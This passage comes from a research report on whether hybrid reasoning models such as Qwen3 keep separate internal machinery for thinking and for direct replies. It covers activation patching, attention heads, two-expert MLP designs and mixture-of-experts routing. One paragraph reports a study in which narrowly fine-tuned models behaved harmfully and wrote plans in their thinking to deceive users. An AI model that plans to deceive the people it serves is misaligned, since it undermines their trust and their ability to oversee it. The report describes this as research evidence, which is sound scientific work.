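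The exaggerated models also began to write a closing think tag. The tag serves no purpose in no-think mode, because the template has already closed the think block and the reward ignores the tag. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 no-think responses, and neither did the model with the actual trained weights. At c = 3, the tag appeared in 51% of responses. Across all settings, 443 responses contained it, each only once, and none contained an opening tag. Its median position was 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in think mode. The text after it most often began with the same words as the final answers in think mode.

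This is one of the few results that bear on the transition from thinking to reply. Nobody trained these models to split their no-think output into two parts, but moving the weights further in the direction of the training brought back the deliberation, the tag and the restart as a finished answer. The change to reply style appears to be part of a learned routine that one policy can run from start to finish. The result doesn't rule out a separate speaking system that takes over after the tag, but it makes it hard to treat the tag as an external switch, since the model produced it at the usual point without being in think mode.

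### Eight dimensions and a few heads

To test the trained model itself, Zhu and colleagues looked for the part of its activations that separates the modes. They ran the original model on the same no-think responses twice, once after a think-mode prompt and once after a no-think prompt. At each layer, they took the average difference in activations between the two runs, plus seven further directions that captured most of the remaining variation. These eight directions span a subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space.

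They then had one model generate text while the other processed the same tokens. At 35 of the 36 layers, they replaced the generating model's activations within the subspace with the other model's, and left everything outside the subspace unchanged. Without this patching, the trained model scored 0.411 and the original 0.189, a gain of 0.222.

| What they exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
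|---|---|---|
| Eight-dimensional think subspace | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions of greatest variance in no-think activations | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

Replacing the think subspace lowered the trained model's accuracy to 0.244. This was 0.117 lower than its accuracy after replacing the directions of greatest variance, a comparison the researchers had chosen in advance. If the 180 responses per condition were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 0.09, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

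Zhu and colleagues next asked where the mode signal enters. The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty think block, which can affect later tokens only through attention. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, while seven of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads gave it at least 10%. The researchers stopped selected heads in the original model from attending to the block and measured how much closer its next-token predictions came to those of think mode. Doing this to every head closed 89% of the difference. Doing it to the 5% of heads that attended to the block most closed 72%, compared with 3% for random heads.

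The effects of training pass through some of the same heads. Giving the original Qwen3-8B the trained model's output from a single head, head 19 in layer 18, moved its activations 44% as far towards think mode as training had. That head was in the top 0.2% for attention to the block. The percentages for different heads cannot be added together, and they were measured on fixed texts, without the model generating anything. They show how the model registers its mode, but not how much accuracy depends on these heads.

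On those fixed texts, the marker affected the first token far more than any later one. The two modes' predictions differed by 17 to 20 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) at the first token, and by 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that. A response that has begun in one style will mostly continue in it, whatever the marker. At this rate, though, the later differences would add up to between 40 and 60 nats over 2,000 tokens.

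The reward for correct answers may drive this change. Zhu and colleagues sampled responses from the original Qwen3-8B and found that correct attempts at a question looked slightly more like thinking text than wrong attempts at the same question. A single training step on these responses moved the model's activations towards think mode. When they shuffled the rewards among the attempts, the step moved the activations slightly the other way.

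### Same text and different texts

Both papers describe a direction from no-think mode to think mode. Zhu and colleagues held the text constant, so their direction reflects only the marker. Liu and Honavar averaged over whatever the model wrote in each mode, so their direction also reflects the differences between thinking text and direct answers.

Liu and Honavar's results show how much the text contributes. They passed responses written under steering through the original model without steering, and the activations still lay further towards think mode at every depth they measured, including the earliest layers. In Zhu and colleagues' trained model, by contrast, the shift along the same-text direction was absent from the first ten layers and appeared at around layers 12 to 14. An effect of the words would appear in the early layers, while information about the marker has to reach each token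 through attention.

The difference may also help explain why the two papers attribute different shares of the gain to a single direction. Counter-steering along the different-texts direction removed 42% of the gain in Liu and Honavar's GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B, while replacing the same-text direction removed 22% in Zhu and colleagues' model. The comparison is rough because the training runs, test problems and interventions all differed.

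Zhu and colleagues also steered the original Qwen3-8B along a different-texts direction like Liu and Honavar's. At half strength, the steered model wrote about as many reflection words as the trained model, 12.4 per response, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. Reflection words alone are therefore a poor measure of how much useful deliberation has leaked.

The same-text measurement is more informative about whether there is separate machinery. When the trained Qwen3-8B read identical text in no-think mode, its activations were 56% of the way towards think mode along this direction. Training had changed how the model responded to the no-think marker as well as what it wrote. The activations also shifted by about the same amount at right angles to the direction, and the researchers do not identify what that shift represents.

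### A movable gate or an insulated think mode

Most of these results fit a shared core with a gate. A few heads detect the marker, a small subspace carries much of its effect, and training in no-think mode changes how strongly that signal suppresses deliberation. The accuracy ceiling also fits this account. When Liu and Honavar steered their best GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B further along v, it reached 55.3% in no-think mode, close to the original model's 55.7% in think mode. Channel-conditioned style can explain much of the same evidence if the marker controls both a policy's tone and how much it deliberates.

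Think mode may instead be partly insulated from no-think training. The small change in the think average supports this, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that direct solutions hardly affected think mode. But the average may have changed little because there was limited room for more deliberation, and the direct solutions may have had little effect because they made up a small share of the training tokens.

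Think-mode accuracy after no-think training would help to decide between these readings, but the results tables in both leakage papers include it only for the original models. In Liu and Honavar's example, 17.1 points remained after counter-steering. If they reflect better mathematics in machinery that both modes use, think mode should also have improved, or should now solve the same problems in fewer tokens. If think mode gained nothing on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement, that would favour insulation.

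There is some evidence of transfer from narrow fine-tuning on other behaviour. In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful behaviour in a narrow area with thinking switched off, then tested them with thinking switched on. The models behaved badly on unrelated requests, and some of their thinking passages contained plans to deceive the user. Think mode was therefore not fully insulated from training done without it. However, harmful intentions may depend on parts of the model that both modes share, unlike some other skills.

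*GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic grading for AI tutors, reports a more disruptive effect. Switching thinking on did almost no harm before the model was fine-tuned on the grading task, but afterwards it lowered one score from 0.72 to 0.22. The thinking passage was empty, and the model wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems instead of giving the required labels. Adding examples enriched with reasoning to the training data brought the score back to 0.72. If the original examples had no thinking in them, training on direct answers badly disrupted think mode. But a model that has lost the expected format may be damaged, and the damage would look similar whether the two modes share machinery or use separate machinery.

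The two leakage papers used only competition mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They provide strong evidence that deliberation carries over from one mode to the other, but almost none about whether a way of addressing people would also carry over.

A limited search found no experiment that trained a tone or persona in either a model's thinking or its replies and then measured it in the other. A researcher could train a model to reply warmly to beginners while computing the update only from the reply tokens, with the thinking passages fixed. The researcher could then check whether the model's thinking on new problems had also become warmer, but would need to score drafts of the reply separately from the rest of the thinking. The reverse experiment would train the same tone into the drafts alone and test whether it appeared in replies written without a draft.

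## Models built with separate parts

Engineers can build models that come close to having separate parts, and others in which a marker does little more than change the style. Researchers can try their tests on both kinds before using them on ordinary reasoning models. Without those results for comparison, they would learn little from finding that an ablation harms a model's replies twice as much as its thinking.

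Research on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, offers a precedent. Nobody knows the ideal routing for ordinary text, so *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses training text from clearly distinct domains and a reference router that assigns experts by domain. The reference router outperformed every learned method tested, so researchers can judge how specialised a learned router's experts are by how closely its choices match the reference.

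### An expert for each mode

*Path-Lock Expert* describes a model with a known boundary between think mode and no-think mode. Each layer has one set of attention heads, as usual, but two MLPs of the same shape. If a is the vector at a token after attention, the layer's output is

h = a + MLP_r(norm(a))

where r is 1 in think mode and 0 in no-think mode. The last control word in the prompt sets r, which then stays the same in every layer until the response ends. The modes share everything except the MLPs. The model stores about 1.67 times as many weights as the original, but uses no more of them for any one response.

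Both experts start as copies of the original model's MLP. A no-think example runs only through the no-think expert, so the gradient for the think expert is exactly zero, and the reverse holds for a think example. The shared weights learn from both. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, the difference between the experts after a series of paired steps is

β_1 − β_0 = −η Σ (g_1 − g_0)

where β_1 and β_0 are the weights of the think and no-think experts, and g_1 and g_0 are their gradients at each step. The experts therefore diverge only as far as the two kinds of example pull them apart.

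The paper also estimates what a single MLP loses by serving both modes. Hold the shared weights fixed, and suppose that each mode has its own best MLP weights, β_0* and β_1*, with the loss rising quadratically away from them at a curvature H. If π_0 and π_1 are the shares of the two kinds of example, the extra loss is

½ π_0 π_1 (β_0* − β_1*)ᵀ H (β_0* − β_1*)

If a single weight has a best value of 0 in one mode and 2 in the other, with a curvature of 1 and equal shares, the dense model settles at 1 and its loss is 0.5 higher than with separate weights. If the best weights are the same in both modes, sharing them adds no loss. A large dense MLP might also avoid much of the compromise by using different neurons in each mode, so only an experiment can show how much separation helps.

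### Results against a dense model

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 27,000 thinking traces and 27,000 direct answers. The dense baseline used the same starting model and data, and followed the recipe described earlier, which teaches thinking first. The table gives results on AIME 2024. Reflective tokens are words such as "wait" and "hmm".

| | Dense model | Two-expert model |
|---|---|---|
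| Reflective tokens per no-think response | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| Average no-think length (tokens) | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| No-think accuracy | 35.33% | 44.67% |
| Think accuracy | 60.00% | 61.33% |

The gain in no-think accuracy is about three of the test's 30 problems, and for this model it did not appear on the other three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, reflective tokens fell from 5.34 to 0.23 per response and response length fell from 2,514 to 736 tokens, but accuracy stayed at about 46%. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the two-expert model had higher no-think accuracy than the dense one on all four tests.

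Counts of reflective tokens depend heavily on test conditions. The paper reports 0.17 per response in one table and 2.54 in another for the released hybrid Qwen3-4B in no-think mode on AIME 2024. The counts are therefore useful mainly for comparing models within one set of tests.

The researchers also compared the design with fully separate models. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, they trained one model only on thinking traces, another only on direct answers, and a two-expert model on both. On MATH-500, the thinking-only model scored 80.5% and the direct-answer model scored 64.3%. The two-expert model scored 82.4% when thinking and 64.5% when answering directly, so sharing the attention heads did little harm to accuracy. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage over the dense model came from separating the modes and how much from having more weights to train. Training a two-expert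 model with examples assigned to experts at random would help distinguish these effects.

Another possible explanation for the results is that the two-expert model imitated the style of its teacher, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that wrote the direct answers used in training. The best control for this is the dense baseline, which learned from the same answers. As a further control, the researchers retrained the two-expert model on answers that a stronger model had condensed from full chains of thought, leaving out the reasoning. The original figures in the table match those for the hybrid Qwen3-4B, not the Instruct model used above.

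| Test and mode | Original direct answers | Condensed direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, no-think | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| AIME 2024, think | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| MATH-500, no-think | 80.8% | 64.3% |
| MATH-500, think | 94.8% | 91.0% |

*Path-Lock Expert* argues that if imitation of the teacher explained the gains, condensed answers should have improved no-think accuracy. This argument is weak because condensing the answers also removed worked steps that the model probably needs to solve the problems. The control does show that the content of the direct answers matters more than the architecture. Condensing the answers changed no-think accuracy on AIME 2024 by 36.7 points, about four times the gain from the second expert.

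The think expert never learns from direct answers, so if the thinking traces stayed the same, the drop in think mode must have come either through the shared weights or from chance variation between training runs. Even a model with separate MLPs may therefore show some transfer.

### What the design separates

One expert writes both the thinking and the reply in think mode, and the other writes replies in no-think mode. Because both experts address the reader and the closing think tag doesn't change which one is active, the design separates the two modes but not speaking from thinking.

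*Path-Lock Expert* suggests that the experts differ more in "expression policy" than in "core competence". It argues that attention builds a common representation of the problem and the MLPs push it towards different words. It supports this by approximating how each expert changes the next-token scores. Its experiments measured accuracy, length and reflective words, so they can't show whether either expert adapts text to a reader.

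The benefit of built-in separation also does not show that ordinary training produces separate parts. If anything, it is slight evidence against complete separation in the dense model, because a second MLP would have helped less if fine-tuning had already given each mode its own neurons.

Some deliberation still leaked into no-think mode. On AIME 2024, the two-expert model wrote 0.02 reflective tokens per no-think response when built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.35 when built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.39 when built from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. The researchers suspect that the shared attention heads retain effects of earlier reasoning training. But the no-think expert began as a copy of an MLP that had also been through that training, so it could retain them too. Training only the no-think expert further, with everything else frozen, would help to locate the cause by testing whether the leakage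 can be removed without changing the attention heads.

### Expert use in ordinary mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss could develop separate parts for thinking and replying without anyone designing them to. If reply tokens regularly went to different experts from thinking tokens, that would be stronger evidence of separation than a successful probe.

But a router calculates its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state by a matrix, so anything that changes the hidden state can change the choice of experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) therefore attributes routing patterns to the geometry of hidden states, not necessarily to subject expertise.

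The only direct comparison of thinking and replies found for this report is a side experiment in a paper on model compression. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 878 requests to translate C++ programs into Python. They counted how many tokens each expert processed in the prompt, the thinking and the answer. Some experts were more active in the thinking and others in the answer, while many formed a shared core. They describe the result as "not a clean split into two disjoint expert sets".

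This looks like a shared core with some specialisation, but the specialisation may have little to do with the thinking and answer channels. The requests asked for only the translated program, so the answers were mostly Python code. The thinking could discuss the problem in prose. An expert that responds to code would look like an expert for answers. Sharma and colleagues report no control for vocabulary or topic, and did not ablate the experts that differed between phases.

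They also found more inactive experts in the answers than in the thinking. A difference in length could partly explain this. For example, an expert chosen for one token in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of going unused in 100,000 answer tokens, but almost no chance of going unused in a million thinking tokens. Comparing equal numbers of tokens would remove this effect.

Vocabulary is a serious problem for any such comparison. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) identifies "cognitive experts" by how often they are active on think tags and words such as "recheck". Experts chosen this way will tend to be more active in thinking because those tokens occur there. Matching exact words is not enough. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 sends "wait" and related words, such as "probably" and "attempt", to a small, consistent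 set of experts.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used better controls in *Routes of Reasoning*, a study of routing within the thinking. They divided 330 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's thinking passages into 78,955 short segments, had GPT-5.5 label each as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion, and trained classifiers to predict the labels. The scores below are averages over the six labels of a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect.

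| Information given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Router scores | 0.709 |
| Input embeddings of the tokens | 0.624 |
| Word frequencies | 0.566 |
| Position in the passage | 0.124 |

Routing therefore carries information about what a segment does beyond the words it contains. On segments of at least six tokens, the score was still 0.677 without the first five tokens, where a word such as "wait" often appears. The experts associated with a behaviour also helped identify it in other subjects. However, these results depend on one model's labels, and Wang and colleagues report no check of those labels against human judgement.

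The finding makes differences between channels harder to interpret. The comparison using Bloom's taxonomy showed that replies contain proportionally more calculation and less checking than thinking passages. If routing depends on the kind of step, the two channels will use different experts even when the channel itself has no effect on routing. A fair comparison would match steps of the same kind across channels, such as calculation with calculation.

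Wang and colleagues also tested what the experts do by making the router avoid some of them. When it avoided 200 combinations of layer and expert associated with planning, Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses to 100 mathematics problems became 22% shorter. Avoiding those associated with reflection made responses 5% longer, even though reflection seems the more obvious cause of repeated checking. In a related experiment, Qwen3.6 still planned when its planning experts were suppressed, but it more often planned to finish. It ended its thinking within about 170 tokens 17% of the time, compared with 5% normally. Similarly, an expert that is more active in replies might do something quite different from writing for a reader.

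Finding that blocking an expert has no effect would also be hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues blocked the half of the experts with the smallest weights in each of the last five layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. By their automatic measure, 419 of 500 translations remained the same as or similar to the originals. When a router can't use one expert, it selects another, which may have a similar effect. Researchers would need to block groups of experts with similar effects before concluding that replies don't depend on them.

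Placing the same text in both channels would control for vocabulary and topic. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, so two random selections would share 0.5 experts on average. If the selections for identical text shared nearly all eight experts, the marker would have little influence on routing. If they shared only a few, researchers would next need to test whether a change of style within one channel altered the selections as much. This test could follow *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, which compares expert use when a model explains the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and when it explains different concepts in the same style. Expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the paired prompts, and any differences appeared only as it generated its responses, so researchers need to track expert use through complete responses.

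### Separately released models

Developers can also separate the modes completely by training two models. In July 2025, three months after releasing its hybrid Qwen3 models, Qwen announced on X that it had talked with its community and would stop using hybrid thinking. It would instead train Instruct and Thinking models separately to get "the best quality possible" (quoted in VentureBeat). Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, dates the first two large models to 21 and 25 July.

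The decision suggests that Qwen saw a drawback in combining the modes, which would fit the idea that they compete for the same weights. But the statement includes no measurements or explanation of the cause. Qwen later returned to combined models. According to the model card in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*, Qwen3.5 models support both modes.

The Thinking model still writes its own replies, and the Instruct model can deliberate in its replies, so separate training also did not divide thinking and speaking between the two models. *Path-Lock Expert* tested the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024 before any fine-tuning. The model averaged 9,932 tokens and about two reflective tokens per response, and scored 63.33%. Adding a no-think control word shortened its responses only to 7,950 tokens and lowered its score to 56.67%. The model has no thinking channel and had apparently learned to do much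 of its thinking in the reply.

Two separate models are almost too easy as a reference case, because training or damaging one can't affect the other and every component belongs to only one of them. A test could succeed on such a pair and still miss a separate part that depends on attention heads used by both channels.

### A marker that only changes style

The opposite reference case is a single dense model with a tag for style. *CTRL* (2019), which predates reasoning models, puts a control code c at the start of each training text and learns

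p(x | c) = ∏ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, c)

The same network writes text for every code. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a Swedish model with the same structure, adds an ending code to mark where text in a genre stops. Its opening and ending codes are single tokens, so they closely resemble a pair of think tags.

These models are useful precedents but imperfect for comparison. Their codes stand for different domains, so changing the code can change the topic as well as the style. Training could also have given some domains their own neurons.

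For a cleaner reference, a researcher could freeze all the weights of a trained model, add two new tokens, and train only their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the input. One token would introduce solutions written as self-talk, and the other would introduce the same solutions written as polished explanations. The original model might already have separate parts for the two styles, but this training could not add any, because it could only change how the existing parts are used.

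### Calibrating the tests

A reference model with separate parts needs its boundary between the thinking and the reply. The two-expert design could be changed so that one expert processes the prompt and the thinking, and the other takes over after the closing think tag and produces every reply. The two channels would still share attention.

Training this model requires more care than training the original, because reply tokens attend to vectors that the thinking expert helped to compute. An error in the reply would send a gradient back to the thinking expert. The researcher would have to block that gradient to keep the experts' training separate, but the reply expert could still read the thinking.

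Both reference models should be the same size as the model under study and should be trained on that model's responses as far as possible. Otherwise, differences in skill or wording might affect the test results. The table shows what each test could reveal.

| Test | Style-tag model | Model with a reply expert | Use in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the channel | Probably near-perfect accuracy | Probably near-perfect accuracy | If both scores are high, accuracy cannot distinguish the cases |
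| Search for components whose ablation harms only replies | Apparent discoveries, which give a false-alarm rate | The share of the reply expert's important neurons that the search finds | Shows how far to trust both discoveries and failures |
| Effect on thinking of training only replies | Probably large | Probably smaller, through the shared weights | Gives two ends of a scale for transfer |

Suppose that training replies changes the thinking 80% as much as the replies in the style-tag model, 20% as much in the model with a reply expert and 65% as much in an ordinary reasoning model. The ordinary model's position between the two is

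(80 − 65) / (80 − 20) = 0.25

On this test, the model being tested is a quarter of the way from the style-tag model to the one built with separate parts. The same calculation for a probe would be undefined if both reference models scored 99%, because the denominator would be zero. Researchers could instead measure how far apart the channels are on identical text.

Building models with separate MLPs in a quarter, half or all of their layers would show how each score changes with the amount of separation, which may not be linear. Training each design several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the scores for different designs overlapped widely, the test would be too imprecise to place an ordinary model between them.

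Calibration could also help interpret experiments that train one mode and measure the other. In the GRPO experiment with Qwen3-8B, the think average moved about 15% as far as the no-think average. Repeating the training on a dense model and on one with an expert for each mode would show whether 15% is unusually small. If both models gave about the same figure, the 15% would not be evidence that the modes are insulated from each other.

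None of these reference models has a part known to serve communication. To build such a part, a researcher could freeze a model and add a small module that is active only in replies. The researcher would train the module on pairs of replies to the same question and thinking passage, with one reply written for a child and the other for a specialist. The tests should then show that removing the module makes replies less suited to their readers but leaves the thinking unchanged. A similar module trained only to put answers in boxes would be a useful control, because a test for communication should distinguish the two modules.
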